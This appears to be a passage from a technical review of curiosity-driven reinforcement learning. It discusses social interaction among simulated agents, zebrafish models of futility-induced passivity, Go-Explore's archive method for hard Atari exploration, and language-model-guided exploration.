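*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) came closer to separating a living partner from something that merely moves. It simulated an experiment in which two people, each with only a computer mouse, move along a circle and feel a buzz when they meet something. A person can meet the partner, a fixed object or the partner's "shadow", which copies the partner's every movement at a constant distance. Only a meeting with the partner is mutual, because someone whose shadow is touched feels nothing and has no reason to react. Human pairs spend most of their time with each other.

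In the simulation, two learning agents took the people's places. Each agent had a network that predicted whether it would meet something at the next step and how confident it was in that prediction. If p is the confidence, the curiosity reward was

- 1 − p when the prediction was correct;
- p raised to a fixed power when the prediction was wrong.

Once the network became reliable, an agent got the most reward by finding places where a confident prediction failed. The two agents briefly showed a strong preference for each other, but not over training as a whole. Fernando and colleagues explain that a limited predictor always has weak spots, so an agent can find surprises without a partner.

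The agents did prefer each other under rewards for reciprocity. One rewarded an agent for repeating a pattern of meetings it had just felt, and for feeling a pattern it had just produced. Another rewarded recent increases in how much information an agent's actions carried about what it felt next, and in how much its sensations carried about its next actions. Under these rewards, an agent got nothing from fixed objects and little from shadows.

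The agents calculated these rewards from their own actions and sensations, without being told which object was the partner. The designers had therefore built in a preference for give-and-take rather than a detector for other agents. That preference is more specific than curiosity but less specific than a preference for people.

This counts against the idea that any kind of curiosity will lead agents to interact with each other, but only indirectly against γ-Progress. The curiosity reward in this experiment was for failed predictions rather than for improvement in prediction. A γ-Progress agent might do better with a partner that is also learning, because the partner's changing habits would keep giving it something new to learn. Kim and colleagues had named a room full of curious agents as a next step.

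### A caregiver that waits for the infant to point

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) made the curious agent a simulated infant that could move around a room, turn and swing two jointed arms. The room contained two balls and a caregiver that followed a script. At the start of each episode, the caregiver stood and watched the infant. If the infant faced something with an arm held straight out for five steps, the caregiver treated this as pointing and began one of three games. Pointing at the caregiver started hide-and-seek. Pointing at the pink ball made the caregiver roll it to the infant, and pointing at the green ball made the caregiver throw it around the room and chase it.

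The infants received only an intrinsic reward. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each game began, averaged over three runs of 20 million steps.

| Intrinsic reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Chasing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Random network distillation | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
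| δ-Progress | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| γ-Progress | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in Kim and colleagues' room. γ-Progress did worse than random actions, while disagreement and random network distillation did best. This is partly because there was no noise sphere to distract agents trained on the rewards that had made them fixate on noise. Disagreement also used ten models here instead of three.

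The caregiver's script probably explains much of the rest. In Kim and colleagues' room, most animate spheres moved whether or not the agent was watching, so the agent could find something to learn just by looking. Doyle and colleagues' caregiver did nothing until the infant pointed. Before the first game there was almost nothing to learn about the caregiver, so a reward for learning progress gave the infant no reason to point. A reward for unfamiliar situations encourages new positions and postures, some of which count as pointing. The infants' movements fit this explanation. On a scale where 100 means that an infant used the whole room evenly, γ-Progress scored 38, random network distillation 87 and disagreement 93.

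Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise without a social reward or a special module. Their results support this, but the interaction was often a by-product of interest in balls. With random network distillation, the infant started a game in 91% of episodes but pointed at the caregiver in only 15%. Disagreement was the only reward that led the infant to point at the caregiver more often than random actions did (38% versus 30%). The pointing percentages somewhat understate interest in the caregiver, because an infant that pointed at a ball first had already started another game. With prediction error, the infant often started the rolling game but then mostly knocked the ball back and forth between its own arms, where the ball stayed hard to predict.

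The caregiver was also the infant's best source of new experiences, since it was likely to be the first to set a ball in motion. The adult robot in the Playground Experiment played a similar role, because the experimenters had programmed it to answer the learner. In both cases, a general reward led to social behaviour in a world where the designers had made another agent unusually rewarding to engage with.

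In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues measured what the infant gained from this. They used the disagreement reward and varied how often the caregiver would respond to pointing, from 1% to 99% of episodes. Infants with attentive caregivers learned to predict the balls and the caregiver much better in lively scenes, and did only slightly worse in quiet ones. Infants with inattentive caregivers concentrated on their own bodies.

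The same laboratory has studied why infants stay close to their caregivers, using rewards other than curiosity. In Zhou, Doyle and colleagues' *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning* (2025), a simulated infant earns one reward for exploring and another for being comforted when distressed. With a comforting caregiver, infants that were slow to calm down on their own learned to explore and to return when upset. *Does Infantile Attachment Require Intrinsic Reward?* reports preliminary results from a similar world, where rewards from the caregiver and the surroundings were enough to produce attachment-like behaviour, though an added reward for staying close made some of it more realistic. These infants stayed near the caregiver for comfort, so they would have a reason to return even after learning everything about the caregiver's behaviour.

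## Simulated fish driven by curiosity

The infants in Doyle and colleagues' simulation concentrated on their own bodies when the caregiver rarely responded. Hadi's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* describes a more extreme case from a talk by Keller, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Keller showed a video of a simulated swimmer that was rewarded for prediction error. The swimmer never went near a ball in the water and only twitched its joints.

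Hadi explains that twitching produced enough prediction error to sustain the reward, so the swimmer had no incentive to behave in more structured ways. This is one video without measurements, but it shows an agent ignoring its surroundings because of its own body's movements, with no noisy television present.

Keller's published work concerns a later stage, when a curious agent has learned all it can from its surroundings. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* that the usual curiosity rewards then stop guiding the agent, while a reward based on a frozen memory of the agent's native environment kept guiding it.

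### Zebrafish that give up and try again

Young zebrafish instinctively tend to swim along with whatever they see flowing past, which keeps them in place in a current. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, used this tendency to study what fish do when swimming no longer seems to move them. They held each fish in a gel with its tail free and projected moving stripes below it to simulate drifting. In the "closed loop" condition, the stripes moved with each swim as if the fish had moved forward, while in the "open loop" condition, swimming did not affect the stripes.

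In the open loop, the fish first swam harder and made struggling movements. They then stopped swimming for tens of seconds before trying and giving up again. Biologists call these pauses futility-induced passivity.

Astroglia, which are brain cells other than neurons, help make the fish passive. Neurons that release norepinephrine fire when swimming fails, and calcium then builds up in the astroglia. The astroglia release a substance that turns into adenosine, which activates neurons that suppress swimming. When Chen and colleagues blocked the calcium signal with a drug, the fish still struggled at first but were less likely to become passive.

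Keller and colleagues used recordings from an earlier experiment of this kind by Yu Mu and colleagues. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so the recordings could cover almost the whole brain, including about 130,000 neurons and as many astroglia. Nobody rewarded the fish for swimming or resting, so their alternation between the two is a reasonable test for theories of intrinsic motivation.

### How 3M-Progress computes its reward

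The simulated fish has a body of six segments and controls the force at each of the five joints between them. It receives a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels and information about its joints. Its reward is called Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress, or 3M-Progress, and training has two phases:

1. The fish swims freely in a virtual tank where stripes drift past. It earns a reward for approaching a place ahead of it, and swimming there cancels the drift. The episodes are long enough for it to rest once it arrives, so its world model learns what happens during both swimming and rest.
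2. The researchers freeze this world model at the earliest point where the fish does the task optimally. It becomes the fish's memory of how water normally works.
3. They fix the fish's head in place in an open-loop tank and train a new policy. The reward for reaching a place is gone. A second world model starts from scratch and keeps learning in the new tank.
4. At each step, both models predict what the fish will observe next. The mean squared difference between the two predictions is the mismatch.
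5. The fish keeps a running average of the mismatch, and its reward is

intrinsic reward = |running average of the mismatch − current mismatch|.

The researchers also subtract a penalty for effort. They assume both models make Gaussian predictions with the same fixed spread, so the squared difference is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

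When the fish rests in the open-loop tank, both models predict that the stripes will drift, so the mismatch is small. When it swims, the frozen model predicts that the drift will slow or stop, but the new model has learned that swimming doesn't slow the drift, so the mismatch is large.

The vertical bars stand for the absolute value, so the fish earns a reward when the mismatch differs from its recent average in either direction. The table uses invented numbers to show how this produces alternation. The mismatch is 1 during swimming and 0 during rest, and the running average moves a tenth of the way to the current mismatch at every step. After a long rest, the fish swims for ten steps, rests for ten and swims again.

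| Step | Behaviour | Mismatch | Running average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swimming | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Swimming | 1 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10 | Swimming | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 11 | Resting | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 15 | Resting | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 20 | Resting | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 21 | Swimming | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

At step 11, another step of swimming would have yielded only 0.31, so stopping is better. By step 21, swimming is better again. This alternation can continue forever because the frozen model never learns that swimming is useless here.

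The example is a better explanation of why the fish alternates than of how long each bout lasts. Switching at every step would earn slightly more than switching every ten steps (about 0.47 per step compared with 0.43). In the study, the speed of the running average also affects the rhythm, but its setting is unclear because the published formula doesn't match the text. The formula gives the old average a weight of 0.01 and the new mismatch 0.99, but an average that accumulates evidence over time, as the text describes, would need the opposite weights.

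### Why the other rewards dried up

Keller and colleagues trained the same fish with four other rewards: prediction error in inverse-dynamics features, random network distillation, disagreement among three world models, and γ-Progress, which compares the current world model with a slowly updated older version. None of these agents learned to alternate. They adopted temporary strategies during training, but by the end they either swam constantly or did nothing.

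This failure occurs because the open-loop tank is too easy to learn, not because of noise. The stripes drift steadily whatever the fish does, and each strategy provides a reward only while the fish is still learning from them. Once the world model can predict the stripes, the prediction error is close to zero, the view is familiar, the models in the ensemble agree, and there is no further progress to make.

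Rewards that resist noise are especially vulnerable to this problem. Disagreement and learning progress fade whether a subject is unlearnable or already learned. Once they fade, the reward is the same for swimming and resting, so it cannot maintain a pattern that includes both. An agent that has permanently stopped swimming would also never discover that swimming worked again, whereas a real zebrafish would find out at its next attempt.

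In 3M-Progress, the older model comes from another environment and stays frozen, so it never catches up with the current model as it does in γ-Progress. Further learning by the current model helps because it makes the mismatch between the two less noisy.

The comparison put γ-Progress at somewhat of a disadvantage. At each update, the older model closed 1/100 of the gap to the current one, whereas Kim and colleagues had used 1/2,000 in their room of moving spheres. A slower setting would have made the reward last longer, but the reward would still have run out in a tank this simple.

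Cannell's alternative to curiosity, a reward for empowerment, would probably not have produced the alternation either. According to Hadi, Keller said in the talk that agents seeking empowerment tend to settle into one state of maximum control. In the open-loop tank, the fish cannot control the stripes whether it swims or rests, so it cannot gain empowerment from them. A real fish's passivity looks like a response to lost control, but empowerment alone would not explain why the fish tries swimming again.

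### How closely the simulated fish matched real ones

Within 10 million steps, the fish trained with 3M-Progress began to alternate between short bursts of activity and longer rests, like the real fish.

For a more exact comparison, Keller and colleagues measured the simulated fish's swimming power around each switch between activity and rest. They correlated this with recordings from 11 real fish, and 3M-Progress had the highest correlation of any reward. But they compared 20 seconds of a real fish's behaviour with 20 steps of the simulation, so the measure tests whether the power rises and falls in a similar shape. A simulated fish could score well even if its bouts were the wrong length.

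They then compared brain activity by finding, for each recorded cell, the single unit in the artificial network whose activity correlated with it most closely. Two real fish matched each other almost perfectly by this measure, which set the ceiling for the models. The 3M-Progress network came close to that ceiling for both neurons and astroglia, and was the only model to do best on both behaviour and brain activity. The other models included a simple controller the researchers built by hand from Mu and colleagues' account of the brain circuit.

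Many different computations could produce a match with the fish's brain activity. Hadi points out that two patterns account for nearly all the variation in that activity during this behaviour. To match it, a network only needs units that follow those two patterns. The agent trained on prediction error predicted about 60% of the variation in brain activity, although it never learned to alternate. Keller responded that a model must also match the fish's behaviour before its match with the brain means much.

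The researchers also knew which behaviour they wanted, and they chose the absolute value to encourage the simulated fish to return periodically to states where the two models disagree. The running average plays the same role as the calcium that builds up in the astroglia. They didn't train the network on recordings of the real fish's brain or behaviour, so the match still shows that a reward of this design is enough to produce the alternation. But the design already contained much of what biologists had learned about the fish.

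### What the frozen memory contains

Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI* describes the simulated fish as behaving like a real one "without any prior training". This is true of the open-loop tank, where the fish had never practised giving up. But the first phase was training, and it included a reward that the researchers designed to make the fish swim and then rest. A frozen model trained without examples of rest might not have treated it as normal.

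The frozen memory is therefore a prior, knowledge that the agent has before it meets the environment. Hadi asked Keller whether the first phase stands for development or evolution, since genes largely determine how young zebrafish move. Keller replied that the method works with either interpretation, because it requires only that some process has given the animal a model of its normal surroundings. In the university's article, Keller says more broadly that animal intelligence is "built on top of lots of biological priors".

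This prior concerns physics, specifically what the fish should see when it moves its tail. Neither phase includes another fish. The experiment therefore supports the view that curiosity needs a prior to reproduce some animal behaviour, but it does not support Byrnes's more specific suggestion of a built-in interest in other agents.

The same reward might even make Byrnes's pebbles more attractive. Suppose an agent grew up without pebbles and then moved to a beach. Its new world model would learn the patterns in the pebbles, but its frozen model never would, so their predictions would keep differing. Under γ-Progress, the agent would eventually get bored of the pebbles, but under 3M-Progress it could keep returning to them between periods of doing something familiar. A permanent reward keeps curiosity from running out, but it also removes the boredom that would lead an agent to leave a useless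 subject.

### Artificial fish that learned to stay together

McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, produced social behaviour without a frozen memory of this kind or a reward for being near others. They used a video game engine to recreate the tanks from two earlier studies of real zebrafish, then raised artificial fish in them. Each fish saw the tank through a forward-facing camera and could turn and swim in a flat plane.

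The only reward was curiosity, in one of four versions:

- the error in predicting features learned through inverse dynamics;
- the error in predicting fixed random features;
- random network distillation;
- a contrastive reward, based on how different two successive images were in features that the network had learned to keep similar over short intervals.

All four reward the fish for what is surprising or unfamiliar, so the study tests curiosity without a built-in social drive. It doesn't test rewards based on learning progress or disagreement, which are designed most directly to resist noise.

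In the first experiment, 20 simulated fish trained together for 2 million steps in a tank with white walls, about 20 body lengths on each side. The researchers saved the fish's networks at 20 points during training and compared these points with successive days in the life of real fish. As training went on, pairs of simulated fish stayed closer together and turned towards each other more often, as real zebrafish do when they mature.

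The earlier study, by Hinz and de Polavieja, had summarised the behaviour of real fish in a simple rule:

probability of turning to one side = p × (share of the other fish on that side) + (1 − p) × ½.

Here p is the share of time a fish spends interacting with others. At p = 0, the fish turns left or right at random. Adult zebrafish have a p of 0.54, so if all three of a fish's companions are on its left, it turns left with a probability of 0.54 + 0.46/2 = 0.77. In real fish, p rose from 0.01 at 6 days old to 0.47 at 24 days. With each of the four rewards, the artificial fish ended up with a p at least as high as that of adults.

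The artificial fish differed from real fish in two ways. Real fish often swam side by side, while artificial fish tended to line up one behind another. McGraw and colleagues suggest that both were keeping their companions in view, since real fish have eyes on the sides of their heads and the artificial ones had a single camera at the front. When one side was empty, real fish were as likely to turn towards a single fish on the other side as towards a group of three, while artificial fish turned towards the group more often. An agent that seeks hard-to-predict images would have reason to do this, because three moving fish change the image more than one does.

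### Fish that preferred the colour they grew up with

Another experiment tested whether the artificial fish would prefer their own group. Four orange fish grew up together in a white virtual cup, and four blue fish grew up in another. The researchers then stopped all learning and let each fish choose between a group of its familiar colour and a group of the other colour. Most spent almost all their time with the familiar colour. In the study that inspired the experiment, real zebrafish spent about 62% of their time with the type they had grown up with.

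The eight artificial fish separated by colour when the researchers put them all into one tank. Fish that had grown up alone showed little or no colour preference, as did most fish whose curiosity reward was a thousandth of its usual strength. In this set-up, the fish therefore needed both company and curiosity to develop the preference.

The fish preferred the familiar colour, which is a strange result for a reward based on surprise. It depends on stopping learning before the test. During training, the only fish to follow were of one colour, and following them earned a reward. With its network frozen, each fish kept responding to that colour as it had in training. If it had kept learning, the unfamiliar colour would probably have been more rewarding at first, at least under random network distillation.

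McGraw and colleagues acknowledge this condition and compare the freeze to the critical periods of real animals, when early experience has lasting effects and after which learning slows or stops. The fish no longer received any reward during the test, so the preference is best understood as a habit that curiosity created. McGraw and colleagues made the effects of curiosity last by freezing the policy itself, whereas Keller and colleagues froze the memory that the reward depends on and let the policy keep learning.

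### Whether the tank did the work of a prior

McGraw and colleagues say the social behaviour arises because companions are the least predictable things a newborn sees. Their fish were attracted to unpredictability, so they learned to keep other fish in view. This explanation is convincing for a white tank, where little else moved.

This also explains the noisy-TV problem. The artificial fish were like the prediction-error agent in the invented room, which settled on the person once the screen was gone. Their companions held their attention for a reason that would have applied equally to static, and a reward that filtered out unpredictability more thoroughly might have weakened the attraction.

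The second of the study's three experiments offers some evidence against this interpretation. Sixteen fish, all the same colour, grew up over a virtual seafloor with textured sand, shadows, drifting particles and rippling light. They still formed groups with all four rewards, whichever of the two colours they were, so grouping did not require a bare white tank. But if the particles and light were much the same everywhere, the fish could not have seen more of them by swimming to a particular place, whereas they could keep another fish in view by following it.

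A stricter test would give the fish something unpredictable besides each other, such as a coloured object of the same size that moves along an irregular track, or a panel of static on one wall. The researchers' explanation predicts that fish raised with only the object would follow it, and that fish raised with both the object and companions would divide their time according to which was harder to predict. If the fish still preferred each other, something about companions other than their unpredictability would have to explain it. The control fish raised alone cannot settle this, because they had neither companions nor a substitute.

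On the present evidence, the rearing environment largely took the place of a social prior. The reward made the fish approach whatever was surprising, which in their tank was another fish. McGraw and colleagues infer that evolution would not have needed special mechanisms for social learning, because general ones are enough. That inference holds only for surroundings like those they simulated. In a tank full of more surprising objects, a prior in favour of other fish would still have an effect.

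Upbringing affects social behavior in real fish too. UC San Diego's *Researchers identify brain circuits tied to the behavior of schooling fish* reports that glassfish that had not grown up in groups were much worse at schooling, and their brains processed the sight of other fish in an immature way. Harvard MCB's *How Experience Shapes the Social Brain* reports that young zebrafish adjust their social preferences to how crowded their recent groups were. Both findings fit McGraw and colleagues' account, but they would also fit an innate interest in other fish that needs company to develop. Distinguishing between these explanations requires animals with almost no experience of others, such as newborns.

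For a wild species whose young always hatch among siblings, it may matter little whether a social preference is built in or comes from being raised with others, since the siblings are as reliably present as a gene would be. The designer of an artificial agent has to provide either the preference or the companions. Companions could replace a built-in preference, but only if they remain more rewarding than anything else around the agent, or if the agent stops learning before it finds something more rewarding.

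## Atari exploration that fails without any noise

The artificial fish that McGraw and colleagues raised could reach the most surprising thing in their tank by turning and swimming a few body lengths. In Montezuma's Revenge, the next reward can be hundreds of precise moves away. A curious agent can fail there even if nothing on the screen is random, because it forgets a promising place or cannot get back to it. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) named these failures detachment and derailment and designed an algorithm to avoid both.

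### Detachment: losing track of a promising place

Detachment is an exploring agent's loss of track of promising places it had reached but not finished exploring. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that starts between two mazes and earns a reward for novelty:

1. The agent happens to go west and learns its way through half of the west maze.
2. A random variation in its behaviour takes it east, where everything is new, and it explores the whole east maze.
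3. Meanwhile, its network forgets the way through the west maze, because neural networks tend to overwrite old skills as they learn new ones.

The agent would still earn a high reward for novelty in the unexplored half of the west maze, but it now earns little on the way there. Suppose the reward for visiting a place is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits so far, and the agent has visited each of the first ten places in the west maze 10,000 times. Each now yields 0.01, so the walk to the unexplored part earns only 0.1. The eleventh place would yield 1, but the agent has to get there to find that out. It must relearn the route with almost none of the reward it may have needed to learn it the first time.

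A noise filter does not help, because learning progress and information gain also fade once the world model can predict the first ten places. Ecoffet and colleagues considered letting the reward grow back over time, but the agent could then repeat the same cycle indefinitely. Training on a large store of past experience might prevent the forgetting, but the store would have to keep the data on the west maze until the agent needed it.

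The simulated fish in the open-loop tank also ran out of reward, but they had nothing left to learn, while the agent here still has half a maze to explore. But the two mazes are a thought experiment, and Ecoffet and colleagues offer detachment as a hypothesis about why earlier curious agents stalled. They have more direct evidence for derailment.

### Derailment: failing to get back

Derailment happens when an agent's own exploratory actions stop it from getting back to a promising place. Most reinforcement learning algorithms discover new behaviour by adding some randomness to the agent's actions. The curiosity reward draws the agent back to a place it found interesting, but the randomness continues on the way there and can throw it off the path.

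Suppose that a single random action anywhere on the path is fatal, as it might be on a narrow ledge. If the chance of a random action is ε per step, the agent completes a path of L steps with probability (1 − ε)^L:

| Steps in the path | 5% chance of a random action | 1% chance of a random action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 13% |

With a 5% chance of a random action at each step, the agent completes the 100-step path about once in 170 attempts. At 1%, it gets there much more often but then takes only about one random action in its next 100 steps, so it hardly explores the place it has reached. Starting with a lot of randomness and reducing it during training has the same problem, because little randomness remains by the time the agent can reach the place reliably.

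The agent needs to act predictably in familiar states and experiment in new ones. A network could in principle learn to be certain about its actions in the former and uncertain in the latter, but Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, point out that networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. The usual correction is a bonus for varied actions, which applies equally along the whole path, including the familiar part.

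A curious agent controlled a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors, and the agent earned a task reward only for success. It also received a novelty reward of 1/√n, based on a coarse description of the scene: where the gripper was, whether it touched or grasped the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and how far any door and latch had moved. The description did not include a screen of static, so static could not have distracted the agent.

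In 40 runs of 2 billion frames each, this agent never put the object on the shelf. Go-Explore used the same description and found solutions for all four shelves within 20 million frames. The researchers examined 20 of the curious agent's runs. The gripper grasped the object at least once in every run, but in 18 it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it. The agent had discovered grasping but could not reliably repeat it. This fits derailment, although an agent that was slow to learn a difficult skill might produce similar results.

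### An archive, a return and then exploration

Go-Explore separates getting back to a place from exploring beyond it. Its exploration phase repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a cell from an archive. A cell is a group of similar states, and the archive stores the best known route to each one. Rarely visited cells have a higher chance of selection.
2. Return to the cell without exploring on the way. The simplest method is to reload a saved state of the simulator.
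3. Explore from there. In the Atari games, the agent takes 100 random actions, repeating its previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace a stored route if the agent has found a shorter or higher-scoring one.

Go-Explore's archive prevents detachment, and returning to archived states without exploring along the way prevents derailment. Ecoffet and colleagues compare ordinary curiosity to searching a house with a flashlight, and Go-Explore to turning on the lights room by room.

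The stored routes are fixed sequences of actions, so they work only if the game responds exactly the same way each time. A second phase, called robustification, therefore trains a network that sees only the screen to match or beat these routes while the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random.

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! were the main tests. Pitfall! has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms, and many actions lose points, so ordinary agents learned to stand still or pace near the start. The 2021 results were:

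| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore without knowledge of the game | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| The same, returning by its own actions | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The 2019 version had already scored 43,763 on Montezuma's Revenge without knowledge of the game and 666,474 with it. The human record at the time of the 2021 study was 1.2 million.

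Go-Explore also benefited from reloading the simulator, so we can't infer from these scores how much of the earlier agents' trouble came from detachment and derailment. The version in the last row worked without reloading. It trained a policy to retrace the stored route cell by cell, and it still scored far higher than the earlier algorithms.

Agent57, a system that relied on intrinsic rewards, reached human level on all the standard Atari games at about the same time. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, its tests were easier because the games were mostly deterministic. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) describes work of this kind as using tens of billions of frames. Curiosity without a Go-Explore archive can therefore succeed on these games with enough experience, so forgetting and derailment seem to slow exploration rather than prevent it, at least there.

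### Turning exploration after the return on and off

Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) isolated one part of the remedy in *First Go, then Post-Explore*. Their agents picked a previously visited state as a goal and used a learned policy to reach it. The only difference between the agents was that half then took a number of random actions before the attempt ended, while the other half stopped on arrival.

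The researchers compared agents that explored after arriving with agents that stopped on arrival. They used three grid worlds, two of which contained lava, and two simulated control tasks, a robot arm and a U-shaped maze, and measured how well each agent could reach any state in its world. The agents that explored after arriving did better in all five, even though the extra steps counted against them. After 200,000 steps in a world of four rooms, the agents that stopped on arrival had stayed mostly around the starting room and barely entered the farthest one. The others had thoroughly covered three rooms and begun on the fourth.

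In the two control tasks, there was little difference at the start, when the agents could not yet reach their goals, or at the end, when they had explored everything. Yang and colleagues expect a more lasting benefit in worlds with many bottlenecks.

This is good evidence that exploring after the return helps, but the experiment did not test whether the archive helps, because both kinds of agent could choose from the places they had already visited. It also counted every state as equally worth reaching, so an agent gained as much from learning to reach a useless corner as from learning to reach a door.

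### What the cells are made of

Go-Explore treats a state as new only if its cell is not yet in the archive, so the definition of a cell determines which differences count as interesting. Ecoffet and colleagues used two kinds of cell.

The first requires no knowledge of the game. In 2019, the researchers turned each screen into a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels with about eight levels of brightness. Two screens that shrank to the same tiny image belonged to the same cell. The 2021 version adjusted the size and number of grey levels automatically by maximising

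score = evenness / √(|n/T − 1| + 1),

where n is the number of cells that a sample of screens produces, T is the desired number, and evenness measures how equally the screens are spread over the cells. Producing four times the desired number halves the score. The formula contains nothing about keys, doors or points.

Each pixel of the 11-by-8 image averages about 380 pixels of the original. A small object covering 40 of them changes the average by at most about a tenth of the full brightness range, which is less than one grey level. Picking up a key could therefore leave the cell unchanged, while a large but irrelevant change in the background would create a new one.

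The second kind of cell is based on knowledge of the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, it consists of the character's position, the room, the level and the keys the character holds, including where it found them. In Pitfall!, it is only the position and the room. The researchers wrote small programs that read these facts from the screen. A familiar corridor therefore counts as a new place when the character enters it with a key, but not when an enemy has moved. It also would not count as new if a stranger appeared there who could explain where the next key was.

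For Montezuma's Revenge, knowledge of the game also affected which cells the agent returned to:

selection weight = 0.1^(L − l) × (1/√(v + 1) + (2 − h)/10 + k).

Here L is the highest level reached so far, l is the cell's level, v is how often exploration has passed through the cell, and h is how many of its two horizontal neighbours are in the archive. The key bonus k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at a given position and 0 for the others.

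Suppose two cells on the highest level share a position, both neighbours are known, and exploration has passed through each cell 99 times. The cell without the key has a weight of 0.1 and the cell with the key 1.1, so the agent returns to the latter 11 times as often. If the agent then reaches the next level, both weights fall to a tenth of their previous values.

The cells and weights are not part of the reward, but they give the agent prior knowledge that keys and levels matter. People also bring knowledge of keys and doors to a game they have never played.

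In Pitfall!, similar changes to the selection weights made little difference, so most of the rise from 6,954 to 102,571 points came from defining cells by position and room instead of by tiny images. With these cells, the exploration phase found all 255 rooms.

Go-Explore has no noise filter, so the way its cells are defined also determines whether a noisy television would distract it. Fine static would mostly average out in the tiny images, but a television that switched between random photographs would keep adding new cells to the archive. Cells defined by position and room would be unaffected by anything on the screen, including meaningful content.

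### Letting a language model choose where to return

Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, attribute much of the original Go-Explore's success to these hand-made rules and argue that nobody can write them in advance for every complex environment. They instead use GPT-4 to pick the most promising state in the archive, choose the actions to try from there, and judge whether each new state is interesting enough to keep. This extends OMNI, which used a language model to decide which tasks were worth practising.

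The researchers replaced each decision with an unintelligent rule to see how much that decision contributed. They used three problems: combining four numbers to make 24, putting one object next to another in the BabyAI grid world, and following a recipe in a text game. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three decisions by GPT-4 | 100 | 84 | 92 |
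| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Keep every state | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three replaced | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Original Go-Explore, choosing rarely visited states | 38 | 4 | 0 |

Removing the model's choice of actions hurt performance most in every column, so much of GPT-4's contribution was skill at acting in the game rather than recognizing interesting states. Choosing states at random still lowered performance by 36 percentage points in BabyAI and 16 in the cooking game. Both had 25 attempts per condition, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

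The original Go-Explore could return to any state in its archive, yet it almost never succeeded in the last two problems. That is partly because it had a small budget, such as 250 steps in BabyAI, compared with millions or billions in earlier work. It also lacked the kind of hand-made cells that had helped it in Atari.

GPT-4 was given a description of the environment and told to look for states that were relevant to the task or could lead to further discoveries. Its training on a great deal of human writing helped it recognise steps towards that goal. It had a goal to judge states against, so its judgements were not curiosity in the sense of an interest in anything learnable.

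### Replacing "promising" with an estimate of value

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, object that "promising" is too vague. In their system, GLoW, a language model studies the five best attempts so far and gives important states two values. One is the highest score any attempt reached from there. The other is the model's estimate of what the agent could still achieve if it got past the current obstacle.

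In the text adventure Zork I, for example, the agent might reach a cellar in several attempts and be killed by a troll each time. The cellar then has a low achieved value but a high potential value, so the agent returns to it. The system also compares several attempts from the same starting point, which can show that taking a sword is useful even though it earns no points.

With 1,000 steps per game and the same underlying model, GLoW scored higher than Intelligent Go-Explore in seven of ten text adventures. It scored 73.0 points against 44.3 in Zork I, and 73.7 against 28.3 in Ludicorp. An older method that used 800,000 steps still did better in both games. When Kim and Hwang removed the value estimates but kept the record of good attempts, the Zork I score fell to 62.0. That drop is suggestive at most, since scores varied widely across only three runs.

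GLoW's idea of relevance starts from the game's score. *SENSEI* (2025) instead builds relevance into the intrinsic reward:

exploration reward = interestingness + β × disagreement.

The first term is a large pretrained model's estimate of how interesting a state is, and the second is disagreement among world models. The weight β stays low until the agent reaches a sufficiently interesting state and then rises. The agent therefore first seeks states that the pretrained model rates as interesting, then looks for what the world models cannot yet predict.

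### Full coverage is not relevance

Carlson's TopoExplore improves Go-Explore's search without using any information about what matters. It looks for holes in the archive, which are regions the agent has surrounded but never entered, and returns more often to the cells around the edge of each hole, where there may be an entrance. If repeated attempts from every edge cell fail, it treats the region as sealed.

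TopoExplore found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds with chambers, mazes and bottlenecks, and Go-Explore found it in 152. An agent using random network distillation found it in four with the same number of steps. That agent was at a disadvantage because it had to learn a policy from scratch, while the other two methods could reload saved states from their archives.

In Montezuma's Revenge, looking for holes helped the agent enter surrounded rooms sooner in five of six cases, but such rooms were rare and the score did not improve. Carlson then also told the agent which cells were next to doors and whether it held a key. Over 200 pairs of runs, the median score was 36,000, compared with 31,400 for Go-Explore. According to the agent's records, most of the gain came from favouring doors and keys. Carlson did not test Go-Explore with the same information, so looking for holes may have contributed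 little or nothing to the higher score.

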